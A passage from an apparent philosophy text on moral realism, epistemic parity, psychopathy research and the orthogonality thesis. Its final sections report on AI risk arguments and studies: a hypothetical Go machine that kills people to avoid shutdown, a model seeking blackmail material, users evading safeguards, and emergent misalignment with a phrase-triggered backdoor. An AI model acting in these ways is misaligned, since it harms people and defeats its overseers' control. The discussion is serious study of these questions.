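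Lewis Carroll's tortoise has this stubborn kind of mind. He accepts two premises from Euclid, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he doesn't accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this as a third premise and still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then asks him to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and the same thing happens. The tortoise will not apply modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". As Dreier's comparison with Elena suggested, no further premise would help.

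Other strange minds make no logical mistake. Vera, Frank and Wanda draw balls from a barrel, returning each one before drawing again, and get 4 red and 1 white. Vera began by treating every proportion of red balls, p, as equally likely. The chance of drawing that sequence is p⁴(1 − p), so her probability that the next ball is red is

∫p⁵(1 − p)dp ÷ ∫p⁴(1 − p)dp = (1/42) ÷ (1/30) = 5/7,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession, which adds 1 to the number of red balls and divides by the number of draws plus 2.

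Yudkowsky points out that a different prior would give 2/7, but doesn't specify one. At least two priors would do so. Frank was certain from the start that two sevenths of the balls were red, so no draw changes his estimate. Wanda expects the colours to even out, so she adds 1 to the number of *white* balls drawn, divides by the number of draws plus 2, and takes the result as her probability of red.

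| Probability that the next ball is red | Before any draws | After 4 red and 1 white | After 40 red and 10 white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Frank | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Wanda | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

All three satisfy the axioms of probability and update by conditionalization. If Vera tells Wanda that Wanda's predictions keep failing, Wanda can reply that they are therefore likely to succeed next time.

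### Does this count against objective morality?

Some readers took Yudkowsky to have refuted moral realism. Chris Hallquist (2013), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, replied that the same reasoning applies to every subject. The tortoise rejects a proof in geometry, and minds like Wanda's would reject all of physics. Hallquist added that a mind could get along well in the world and still believe, whatever evidence it saw, that the Earth is a few thousand years old. Nobody concludes from this that the Earth has no particular age. So the fact that some possible mind would reject every argument against cruelty doesn't show that there is no truth about cruelty.

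Hallquist is right about this, but his reply adds no support for morality. In the discussion below his post, a commenter objected that people who hope for universally compelling arguments mean arguments that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, not a rock or a tortoise. The commenter thought that all such minds would eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, or something close to them. But no argument would lead a sane and intelligent paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants only to make paperclips, to value life or justice. Hallquist suspected that some readers were really worried about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that, with minor exceptions, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal.

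The contrast between physics and ethics is plausible, but it depends on what "sufficiently sane" means. Another commenter suspected that the phrase was a dodge. If a sane mind is one that applies modus ponens and expects the future to resemble the past, then anyone can make an argument "universally compelling" by not counting the minds that reject it as sane.

### Three definitions of a sane mind

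No definition of sanity can be justified to every mind it excludes, because a mind that rejects modus ponens, like Lewis Carroll's tortoise, wouldn't be persuaded by an argument for it. A fairer requirement is that someone undecided about cruelty could accept the definition.

Coherence meets this demand, since neither Clara's losses on her two rain tickets nor Ravi's contradictory beliefs about taxes had anything to do with ethics. Coherence also excludes the tortoise, at least if he is certain of his premises and still doubts the conclusion, which the axioms of probability don't allow. But it admits Frank and Wanda. A coherent mind like Wanda's could watch relativity pass a thousand tests and grow more confident that it would fail the next one. So if "sane" means coherent, sane minds needn't agree about physics either, and their disagreements about ethics don't show that ethics is special.

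One of Hallquist's commenters proposed instead that a sane mind tends strongly enough to reach true conclusions from a wide enough variety of evidence. This excludes Wanda, who would do well with a barrel whose owner kept evening out the colours, but badly in most other places. The definition also explains why modus ponens matters, since reasoning against it tends to produce false beliefs. We can test people's reliability about barrels, bridges and diseases without mentioning cruelty.

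The difficulty is whether to test them on cruelty too. Another commenter asked why the paperclip maximiser doesn't count as insane for reaching false conclusions about morality. Some replied that it knows what is moral and doesn't care. Others thought it might use the word "moral" to mean whatever promotes paperclips, and so be talking about something else. If it does have false moral beliefs, its sanity depends on how much they count. Suppose Ben takes a test of 1,000 questions, 20 of them about morality, and gets only those 20 wrong. He scores 98 per cent. A pass mark of 99 per cent would fail him, but it would be hard to justify unless one already thought his moral errors made him irrational. Leaving out the moral questions would pass him, but if this is meant as a complete test of sanity, leaving them out assumes that moral error isn't a failure of reason.

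A neutral examiner could first test people on subjects other than morality, then find out whether those who pass agree about morality. This sensible approach treats their agreement as something to discover, but it doesn't tell us what to think if they disagree.

On a third definition, a rational mind is one that responds to the reasons available to it. This excludes Wanda, who ignores the evidence from the draws, and the man who drinks from a glass that smells of petrol. It excludes Ben only if the stranger's danger gives him a reason that is available to him, so a critic who decides whether to count the danger as such a reason has already decided whether Ben is rational.

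| | Coherent? | Reliable? | Responsive to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tortoise | No | No | No |
| Wanda | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes, unless any moral errors count heavily | Only if the danger gives him no available reason |

A rationalist might avoid assuming an answer by starting with reasons that nearly everybody accepts and showing that moral reasons are no more doubtful. Terence Cuneo argues this way, starting with reasons for belief.

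### Cuneo's parity argument

Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that there are no moral facts, partly because such facts would have to give people reasons whatever they wanted. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Cuneo replies that facts about what we ought to believe have the same feature. Suppose a traveller reads on a departure board that her train leaves at 08:25. She seems to have a reason to believe it even if she would rather the train left at nine. Cuneo calls facts of this kind epistemic facts, and argues as follows:

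1. Unless there are moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. But there are epistemic facts.
3. It follows that there are moral facts.
4. Moral realism is true if there are any moral facts.
5. It is therefore true.

To support the first premise, Cuneo argues that epistemic facts have all the features that make critics suspicious of moral facts. Moral facts apply to people regardless of what they want, depend on ordinary descriptive facts, give people reasons meant to motivate them, fit awkwardly into a scientific picture of the world and explain little of what happens in it. People also disagree about them endlessly.

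Motivation and disagreement are the hardest cases. People don't choose their beliefs, so it sounds odd to say that reasons for belief motivate them. Cuneo answers that epistemic reasons can also bear on what we intend, such as whether to look for more evidence, and that moral reasons can bear on what we believe. He also thinks moral and epistemic questions are too closely connected for only one kind to be deeply disputed. For instance, two people who disagree about whether a religion is credible will often disagree about how to live.

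Cuneo supports the second premise by pointing out that if there were no epistemic facts, nobody would have a reason to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts.

Wallace and Kiesewetter raise a related problem for expressivists, who find practical reasons hard to explain as part of the natural world. If reasons for belief are just as normative, expressivists may have to extend their account to judgements about what it is reasonable to believe.

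If Cuneo is right, a critic can't count Wanda as irrational for ignoring evidence and then count Ben as rational on the ground that no reason could apply to people regardless of what they want. This would show only that some moral facts exist, not that Ben has a reason to throw the rope. But Cuneo also thinks that a norm must relate to human flourishing to count as moral, just as an epistemic norm must relate to truth, and a man's death seems to relate to human flourishing.

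### Is a reasonable belief just a probable one?

Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, rejects the comparison, although he is a moral realist and would have liked it to succeed. He relies on G. E. Moore's open question argument. A hedonist believes that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. If a colleague denies that malicious pleasure is good, the hedonist will think the colleague is mistaken, but not that he misunderstands the word "good". So "good" and "pleasant" don't mean the same thing, even if hedonism is true. Heathwood thinks the same argument applies to any other description we might substitute for "good".

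He then describes Sally, who sees wet streets from her window. She agrees that, given everything she knows, it has very probably rained, but denies that it would be reasonable for her to believe it. Unlike the hedonist's colleague, Sally sounds confused, as if she had said that a man isn't an uncle because his sister's only child is a girl. Heathwood infers that "reasonable to believe" can just mean something like "likely to be true, given one's evidence". This would be a descriptive fact, so a person could accept it without accepting irreducible facts about right and wrong.

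Critics have looked for cases in which one phrase applies and the other doesn't. Richard Rowland considers a healthy man who is in his office today. His being there raises the probability that he will die there today, but it hardly seems a reason to believe that he will. Heathwood answers that it is a very weak reason, and that someone who expected the man to die there on a day when he stayed at home would be even more irrational. In another example, from Cuneo and Kyriacou's *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, a visitor sees what looks like a table, but she has walked past a small placard without noticing it, and the placard identifies the scene as a realistic mural. It seems reasonable for her to believe there is a table, though the placard makes it unlikely. Heathwood replies that the placard isn't part of her evidence, because she doesn't know what is written on it. He adds that even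 a successful counterexample would only lead him to look for a better description, and that Sally's kind of remark would sound just as confused when applied to the new one.

Both answers are reasonable, but the barrel example is a bigger problem for Heathwood's definition. After 4 red balls and 1 white, the probability that the next ball is red is 5/7 by Vera's prior and 2/7 by Wanda's. If "likely" means likely by the believer's own prior, it is reasonable for Wanda to expect a white ball, and the definition excludes hardly any coherent mind. If it means likely by a *reasonable* prior, the definition uses the idea it was supposed to explain. Heathwood could appeal to probabilities that depend only on the evidence, but someone would have to say what they are, and dividing confidence equally won't settle that, just as it didn't for Petra and Omar.

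This offers another explanation of why Sally sounds confused. Heathwood allows that a definition of "good" could survive the open question argument if it implicitly contained a moral term. For example, it makes no sense to say that a being who knows all the moral facts and prizes only what is good would prize something that isn't good. If "likely, given the evidence" implicitly contains the idea of a reasonable prior, Sally's remark is confused for the same reason.

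### Can an error theorist keep the evidence?

In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Christopher Cowie (2014) objects to the use of self-defeat in parity arguments. Cowie grants for the sake of argument that denying all epistemic facts is self-defeating. But denying all moral facts isn't, because someone who thinks that nothing is wrong can still have evidence for thinking so. Epistemic facts therefore have a special claim to acceptance that moral facts lack.

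This shows less than Cowie's title suggests. An error theorist who argues that no reason applies to people regardless of what they want must give up that premise if even one reason for belief does. But that wouldn't show that any moral reason does, and the error theorist can fall back on the weaker principle that we shouldn't believe in such reasons unless denying them would be self-defeating. Cuneo then needs an argument against that principle.

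He could also defend epistemic facts by saying that some beliefs are obviously better justified than others. Cowie replies that it is just as obvious that torturing babies for fun is wrong. If we may appeal to what is obvious, we can reject the error theory directly, and the comparison with beliefs adds nothing.

In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), Cowie presents a dilemma about whether a reason for belief is anything more than evidence that makes a claim more probable. If it is, an error theorist can accept that the departure board makes an 08:25 departure more probable but deny that this gives the traveller any reason, apart from her aims, to believe it. If it isn't, reasons for belief reduce to facts about probability, and error theorists who object only to reasons that can't be reduced to descriptive facts can accept them while still rejecting moral reasons. Cowie considers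 the reply that probability might itself depend on what is reasonable, as the barrel seems to suggest. He answers that this is a separate and disputed view, so a defender of parity who relied on it would take on a further commitment.

Cowie prefers to distinguish evidence from reasons to believe. He compares epistemic norms to the rules of a game or of etiquette, which give a person genuine reasons only if she has some reason to take part. Suppose Talia counts the blades of grass in her garden and leaves the total on a table. Ana glances at it and so has evidence that the number is even. She doesn't care whether it is, and knowing would do her no good. The total supports the truth of the belief, but it is hard to see what counts in favour of her forming it.

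Cowie developed this view in his 2020 book *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*. In a review, Cuneo and Case agree that Ana has no reason to bother with Talia's grass, but deny that her reasons for belief depend on what she wants. They think such reasons depend on whether a belief would contribute to understanding or wisdom, or save a person from ignorance or superstition, and a belief about the number of blades would do neither. To separate these benefits from practical ones, they imagine people like the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whose machines look after them so completely that they can satisfy their desires without reasoning well. Cuneo and Case think these people would still have reasons to avoid superstition, just as the wearer of Plato's ring of Gyges, who can commit crimes unseen, still has a reason not to.

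The comparison is good, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that Gyges has such a reason. Williams said of the man who mistreats his wife that it would be better if he were different, and a Humean could say the same of the passengers. Cuneo and Case have a stronger objection to Cowie's view that people have reason to follow the evidence only because it is prudent. If prudence gives people reasons regardless of what they want, it is open to the same suspicion as morality. If it gives them reasons only through their desires, an error theorist has to explain why moral reasons couldn't work that way too.

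### Ends that need the truth

Even if Cowie is right that epistemic norms matter only because true beliefs are useful, those norms might still be useful to more agents than moral norms are. Hilary Kornblith, whose view Cuneo discusses in *The Normative Web*, points out that whatever people want, they generally need true beliefs to get it. Ana has to know whether the rope will reach the stranger, Ben has to know whether anyone else is bringing one, and the paperclip maximiser has to know where to find metal. Only Ana has any use for concern about the stranger. This would explain why capable minds might agree about physics and disagree about ethics. It also gives a reason, independent of any moral judgement, to prefer Vera's way of predicting to Wanda's.

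A reviewer of *The Normative Web* illustrates the difference with a manual on catching fish. Intelligent seals find it fascinating and come to use "good at catching fish" as a term of praise. Highly intelligent cows admire the manual's accuracy but have no use for it, because they eat grass. Ben might likewise find no mistakes in a complete account of human suffering but have no use for it.

Cuneo replies to Kornblith that some imaginable sets of desires would give a person no use for true beliefs. Such people would have to be very odd, since even a man whose only wish is never to learn who won an election has to know where the newspapers are so that he can avoid them. A better objection is that a belief can be justified even when it frustrates a person's aims. In a case that the reviewer adapts from Cuneo, someone who aims always to believe the worst of you sees you rescue children from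 a fire and can't help concluding that you are brave. His conclusion is justified, seemingly by what he saw, even though he didn't want to reach it.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to morality. Ben wants true beliefs as a means, whereas moral concern, as Ana understands it, means caring about the stranger for his own sake. Few ends require anyone to love truth for its own sake either. The difference is smaller if we compare true beliefs with good conduct, both as means. Gauthier's traders had many different ends, and nearly all of them could gain from honesty, provided that enough other people were honest and could recognise them. But a hermit needs to know which mushrooms are poisonous and has nobody to be honest with, and Ben loses nothing by leaving the rope on the bank if nobody who could retaliate finds out. So true beliefs seem useful to more agents, and in more situations,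 than good conduct.

Not every truth is useful in this way. Ben has to know how deep the river is, and he may need to know what Ana thinks about drowning to predict what she will do, but he doesn't need to know whether she is right. If there is a truth about that, his ends give him no reason to look for it, but that doesn't mean it would be rational for him to ignore it.

That conclusion follows only if we add that rationality requires only what serves an agent's own ends. Humeans accept this premise, but Cuneo rejects it. He thinks that the man who saw you at the fire ought to believe you are courageous, whatever the man wants, and he sees no reason why what people ought to *do* should depend more closely on their desires than what they ought to believe does.

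## Can an informed and capable agent lack moral concern?

Ben, who knows every relevant fact and still leaves the rope on the bank, is invented, as is Gibbard's coherent Caligula, and real examples would be better evidence. A man who doesn't notice that his victim is suffering is merely uninformed. If he notices but doesn't see the suffering as a reason to stop, his case is a problem for the view that rational people with the same information make the same moral judgements. If he agrees that he is doing wrong and carries on unmoved, his case is a problem for the view that moral judgements motivate every rational person.

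### Psychopaths and the teacher's permission

Psychopaths seem the most likely examples. They are callous, feel little guilt and lie easily, and many are impulsive. Researchers who study prisoners usually identify psychopaths with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare), which is scored from 0 to 40.

Much of the debate about psychopaths' moral understanding concerns a test that psychologists first used with children. The experimenter describes someone breaking a rule and asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking in class would be acceptable with the teacher's permission but that hitting would not. They treat only the rule about talking as a convention that the teacher can change.

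In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether 20 men in British high-security hospitals, 10 of them psychopaths by Hare's checklist, distinguished between moral and conventional rules. He told them eight stories about children at school. In four, a child hurt someone or damaged something, and in the other four, a child broke a convention, for instance by talking in class. The non-psychopaths made the distinction, but the psychopaths as a group did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

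The men tended to say that talking in class was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. It would have been less surprising if callous men had said that hitting was fine with the teacher's permission, but they didn't. Blair suggested that patients who hoped for release were trying to show how much they respected rules. If so, their answers may reflect how they wanted to appear more than what they understood.

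In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners with a range of psychopathy scores to pick out the moral violations from a set of acts. They told the prisoners how many there were, so that no one could do well by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict the prisoners' accuracy, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was too little data to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

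Their sample was more than five times as large as Blair's, and their test made it harder for prisoners to answer just to look good. But a prisoner might pass it by picking out the acts that other people consider wrong, much as an atheist can pick out which remarks count as blasphemy. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment on the difference between knowing society's standards and sharing them. Researchers gave American online workers moral dilemmas and asked some whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits gave unusual answers only because they misunderstood society's standards, the link between those traits and the answers should have been the same for both questions. The results suggested that their understanding of society's standards and their own standards both contribute to their answers.

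Other studies suggest that the impairment is limited. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that psychopathic traits were linked to what people said they would do, but found no link to what they judged acceptable. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports three studies of community volunteers, in which psychopathy was linked to unusual judgements about frightening people, but hardly at all to judgements about physically hurting them.

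In a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy correlated at about 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and about 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation associated with psychopathy, which is under 3 per cent for the dilemmas and 1 per cent for the reasoning. Even the larger figure is hard to interpret, because the unusual answer is often to sacrifice one person to save five, which a conscientious utilitarian would also choose.

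So the evidence that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong is weak. But a person can use moral words correctly without making moral judgements. Michael Smith, who thinks that moral judgements motivate rational people, compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who names colours correctly with the help of a machine. We may doubt that she fully understands the word "red". Smith can then say that an unmoved psychopath only seems to judge that hitting is wrong. But Smith then needs a test for real moral judgements that doesn't depend on whether they motivate.

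### A fault of reason or of feeling?

Shaun Nichols used psychopathy to argue against rationalism in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). He accepted Blair's finding that psychopaths fail to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Psychopaths seem to reason about as well as other people, but they respond weakly to signs of distress. Autistic children often find it hard to work out what other people are thinking, but they respond to distress and distinguish moral rules from conventions. Nichols inferred that moral judgement depends on an emotional response rather than on reasoning or taking another person's point of view.

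If Aharoni's result is right, this argument loses its first premise, because psychopaths may judge much as everyone else does. They would then raise the other difficulty for rationalists, because they would make moral judgements without being moved by them. Nichols also reported that most of the students he asked thought a psychopath who doesn't care about hurting people can still understand that it is wrong. This suggests that an unmoved moral judge isn't a contradiction in ordinary speech, though the students' use of the word "understand" can't show that the psychopath is rational.

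Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom argue that psychopaths, who lack moral concern, are not fully rational. Kennett points to psychiatric case histories of psychopaths who throw away a job or a marriage on a whim and can't explain why. She thinks they have little sense that anything beyond the moment, including their own future welfare, gives them a reason to act. Many autistic people struggle to read others' feelings but are scrupulous about doing what they think they have reason to do. Kennett takes this to show that moral concern is based on concern for acting on reasons rather than on empathy.

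In *Moral Unreason* (2005), Maibom argues that psychopaths also fail at ordinary means-end reasoning. A card game that psychologists played with prisoners in the 1980s illustrates the problem. Each card won or lost a few cents, and players could stop whenever they liked. Nine of the first ten cards won, eight of the next ten, and so on down to none. Psychopaths kept playing long after losing cards outnumbered winning ones, and lost more money than other prisoners. When the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds after each card and look at a record of the results, the psychopaths stopped about as soon as the others. They seem to have been able to tell that they should stop, but not to have used that ability without help.

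This is a good defence of rationalism, because someone who can't stop losing money he wants to keep isn't a clear example of a capable agent. But it doesn't show that bad reasoning causes the lack of concern. Plenty of gamblers reason just as badly about their own ends and are still upset by a crying child. The evidence also comes largely from prisons, where researchers are more likely to meet callous people whose plans failed than those whose plans succeeded. A callous and prudent person would be much closer to Ben, and would be less likely to take part in a study.

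### What students ate after a class on meat

People who have some moral concern may still ignore moral arguments. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in a 2020 study. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article and could watch a video, then met for a 50-minute discussion.

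In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also measured purchases directly, using 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent for the students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent for those who had studied charity.

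It was unclear from the first study whether the argument or the video had made the difference. In a follow-up, 730 students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, and half of them also saw footage of factory farms. The footage had no detectable effect on their opinions. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, possibly by more among those who saw the footage. The comparison students this time came from outside the classes, so the evidence about conduct is weaker than in the first study.

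Both studies suggest that a short course of reading and discussion can change what some people do. But Rachels starts from a premise most students already accept, that causing pain is wrong without a good enough reason, and then tells them what happens on farms. Hume's theory can also explain the result, since it allows that people change their conduct when they learn how to avoid something they already object to. The experimenters would have needed students without moral concern to test whether argument can create it.

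### The orthogonality thesis

Everyone in these studies had a human brain and grew up among other people, but an artificial agent need not have either. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that human minds form a small cluster among all possible minds, which is close to an argument Yudkowsky makes. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or offspring. A machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach, and Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

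Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis after perpendicular axes in geometry. A point's position on one axis does not limit its position on the other, and he thinks intelligence and final goals can in principle vary almost as independently.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and his argument depends on this definition. The search for an effective plan can serve any goal. Changing one sign in a chess program that finds the move most likely to win can make it find the move most likely to lose, which takes the same skill. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

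Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire might override those beliefs, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them. It might also be possible to build a powerful planner with nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't deny that there are moral facts, or claim that every intelligent agent is rational. Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays could be an excellent planner, and Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether the man's preference is irrational. Similarly, a machine might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. A Kantian can accept this and say the machine is intelligent but not fully rational. The thesis therefore gives us reason to doubt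 that capable machines will automatically be good, but it doesn't settle whether reason requires anyone to be good.

The orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, is a claim about what is possible, but people often draw stronger conclusions from it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses it to warn that beneficial goals won't emerge automatically as machines get smarter. That follows if "automatically" means "necessarily", but it doesn't follow that harmful goals are likely. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers on AI risk of switching between the claim that harmful goals are possible and the claim that they are likely. How likely a machine is to have a particular goal depends on how people build it.

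Whether a capable agent can lack moral concern may also depend on its environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a weak thesis, that a given goal and level of intelligence can go together in some environment, from a strong one, that they can go together in every environment. They reject the strong thesis. If a machine wants only paperclips, and programmers who can switch it off can also inspect its goals, it may get more paperclips by giving real weight to their welfare than by making promises they wouldn't believe. Like Gauthier's trader Iris, it would then acquire a new final end because the new end serves the old one. But a machine has no such motive if it is far more powerful than everyone else or if nobody can observe its goals.

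### When would moral truth guide a machine?

A philosopher might hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good for a better reason, namely that it would discover what is right. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what would have to be true:

- There is an objectively correct morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
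- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Philosophers dispute each condition. Street denies the first because she thinks that values depend on the valuer. Hume would deny the last, and so would a realist who thinks that someone can know he is doing wrong and not care. Even someone who thinks each condition is fairly likely to be true should be less confident that all three are. If the first has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others has the same chance provided the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent.

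The conditions don't guarantee an outcome that humans would like, either. Häggström mentions Bostrom's worry that the correct morality might require maximising pleasure. A machine guided by it might convert everything within reach, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Häggström was replying to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, who think that a well-known argument about AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The argument runs as follows:

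1. Superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect, and people wouldn't be able to control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent machines could destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence like ours, but greater. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. In the second premise, the word means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one has. If both premises are true only when the word has a different meaning in each, the conclusion doesn't follow.

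Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds ways of carrying out his orders, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may see that she should lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could outwit humanity would have to be like the general, able to step back from its immediate task. They ask why such a machine would not also question its final goal.

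Müller and Cannon discuss an imaginary machine that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. These writers don't suppose it could also work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that stabbing a man hurts him and should therefore be avoided. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the machine some of these thoughts and not others.

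A machine needs to know that stabbing hurts people, because otherwise it couldn't predict what they will do. It can also know that people think stabbing should be avoided. But it might still have no reason of its own to avoid it. Being good at planning doesn't obviously provide one, as the story of the paperclip maximiser and its neighbours suggests.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider whether its goal was a good one. But it would need a standard for comparing goals, and until it changed its mind, that standard would be its current goal. If its goal is to make paperclips and it considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. Usually it will keep its original goal. It might switch if a stronger machine threatened to destroy it but offered to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips in exchange for its help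 with ecosystems. On this account, the machine always uses its intelligence to serve some goal, so the argument about AI needs only one sense of "intelligence".

Müller and Cannon are right that people reason about their goals as well as about how to achieve them. A man who gives up hunting after thinking about the animals has reconsidered whether to hunt at all. But he can usually appeal to something else he cares about, such as not causing pain, so his case doesn't show that a mind with a single final goal would revise it. Most real agents have several goals, and reflection might well change the balance between them.

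Häggström also concedes that his reply to a biologist is somewhat circular. The biologist asked why the machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, and he answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason had never really had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal. If his three conditions hold, it can't, unless that goal happens to be the morally correct one. The dispute therefore depends on whether every intelligent agent can gain moral knowledge and would be moved by it, which neither side claims to have settled.

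### Do intelligence and values come apart in practice?

A goal can be compatible with intelligence in principle but not in any system that someone could build. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They learn to predict the next words in billions of human documents, and absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge.

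Heylighen's argument begins with the number of things an agent could consider. In a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. No agent could work out the consequences of every option and then use a list of values to choose the best. It has to ignore nearly everything from the start, and Heylighen thinks that its values determine what it ignores. An animal notices a predator first, rather than seeing a neutral scene and then evaluating it.

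Heylighen says language models do something similar when they choose likely continuations of a text. If someone asks a model to design a highly efficient paperclip factory, he puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

He is probably right that no agent can think well without some sense of what matters, but what matters for a task needn't matter morally. The best chess programs also avoid examining every sequence of moves, because they have learned which positions tend to lead to a win. Their sense of relevance comes entirely from the goal of winning. A machine that wanted only paperclips would need a much broader sense of relevance, and would have to notice people in order to predict them, but it wouldn't have to care about them.

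Heylighen's own examples also allow for some separation between knowledge and good values. He accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss with, and that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards. If the two always came together, developers wouldn't need the safeguards. His view is more plausible as a claim about where current models' values come from than as a claim that their intelligence couldn't serve other values.

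### How coherent are the preferences of language models?

Heylighen also denies that language models have a single utility function, since their values come from many writers who disagree. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety had reported in 2025 that larger models come surprisingly close to having one. They repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives, and looked for utilities that fit the choices.

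One test was for circular preferences, like John's among desserts. Someone who chose between each pair of three options by tossing a coin would have circular preferences a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models, the chance was below 1 per cent. Larger models' preferences among lotteries also matched the expected utilities of the outcomes more closely.

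OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If this is a real preference, the model has become more coherent without becoming fairer, which the axioms of expected utility allow.

The apparent preference may not be real. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' apparent values changed greatly with the format of the questions, and that small changes in method could reverse a study's conclusions. Forcing a model to choose also hides whether it prefers one outcome, is indifferent, or has a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. Consistent answers to a questionnaire are weaker evidence of values than consistent conduct would be. Mazeika's team did establish that bigger models give more orderly answers under their method. One would not expect this if the answers were simply random, or if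 they came from many conflicting voices, as in Heylighen's picture.

### Teaching a model to write bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of further training could change how a model behaved on subjects the training never covered. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it eight selected questions about other subjects, such as what it would wish for, and classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned. Some recommended that machines enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

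The result seems to depend on the code looking like an attempt to harm an unsuspecting person. When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a class on security, training on it had almost no effect on other answers. In another version, the examples contained flaws only when the request included a particular phrase. The trained model then gave misaligned answers almost only when that phrase appeared.

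That version bears on whether knowledge and values can separate, because the same model, with the same stored knowledge, behaved decently or badly depending on a phrase. A defender of Heylighen could answer that the bad conduct came from human writing too. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that such training strengthens an internal pattern associated with villainous characters in text, and that a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo it. So the model may have learned both good and bad characters from human writing, and the later training may have determined which one it adopted. But if its intelligence can serve either character, its intelligence doesn't determine which one it adopts.

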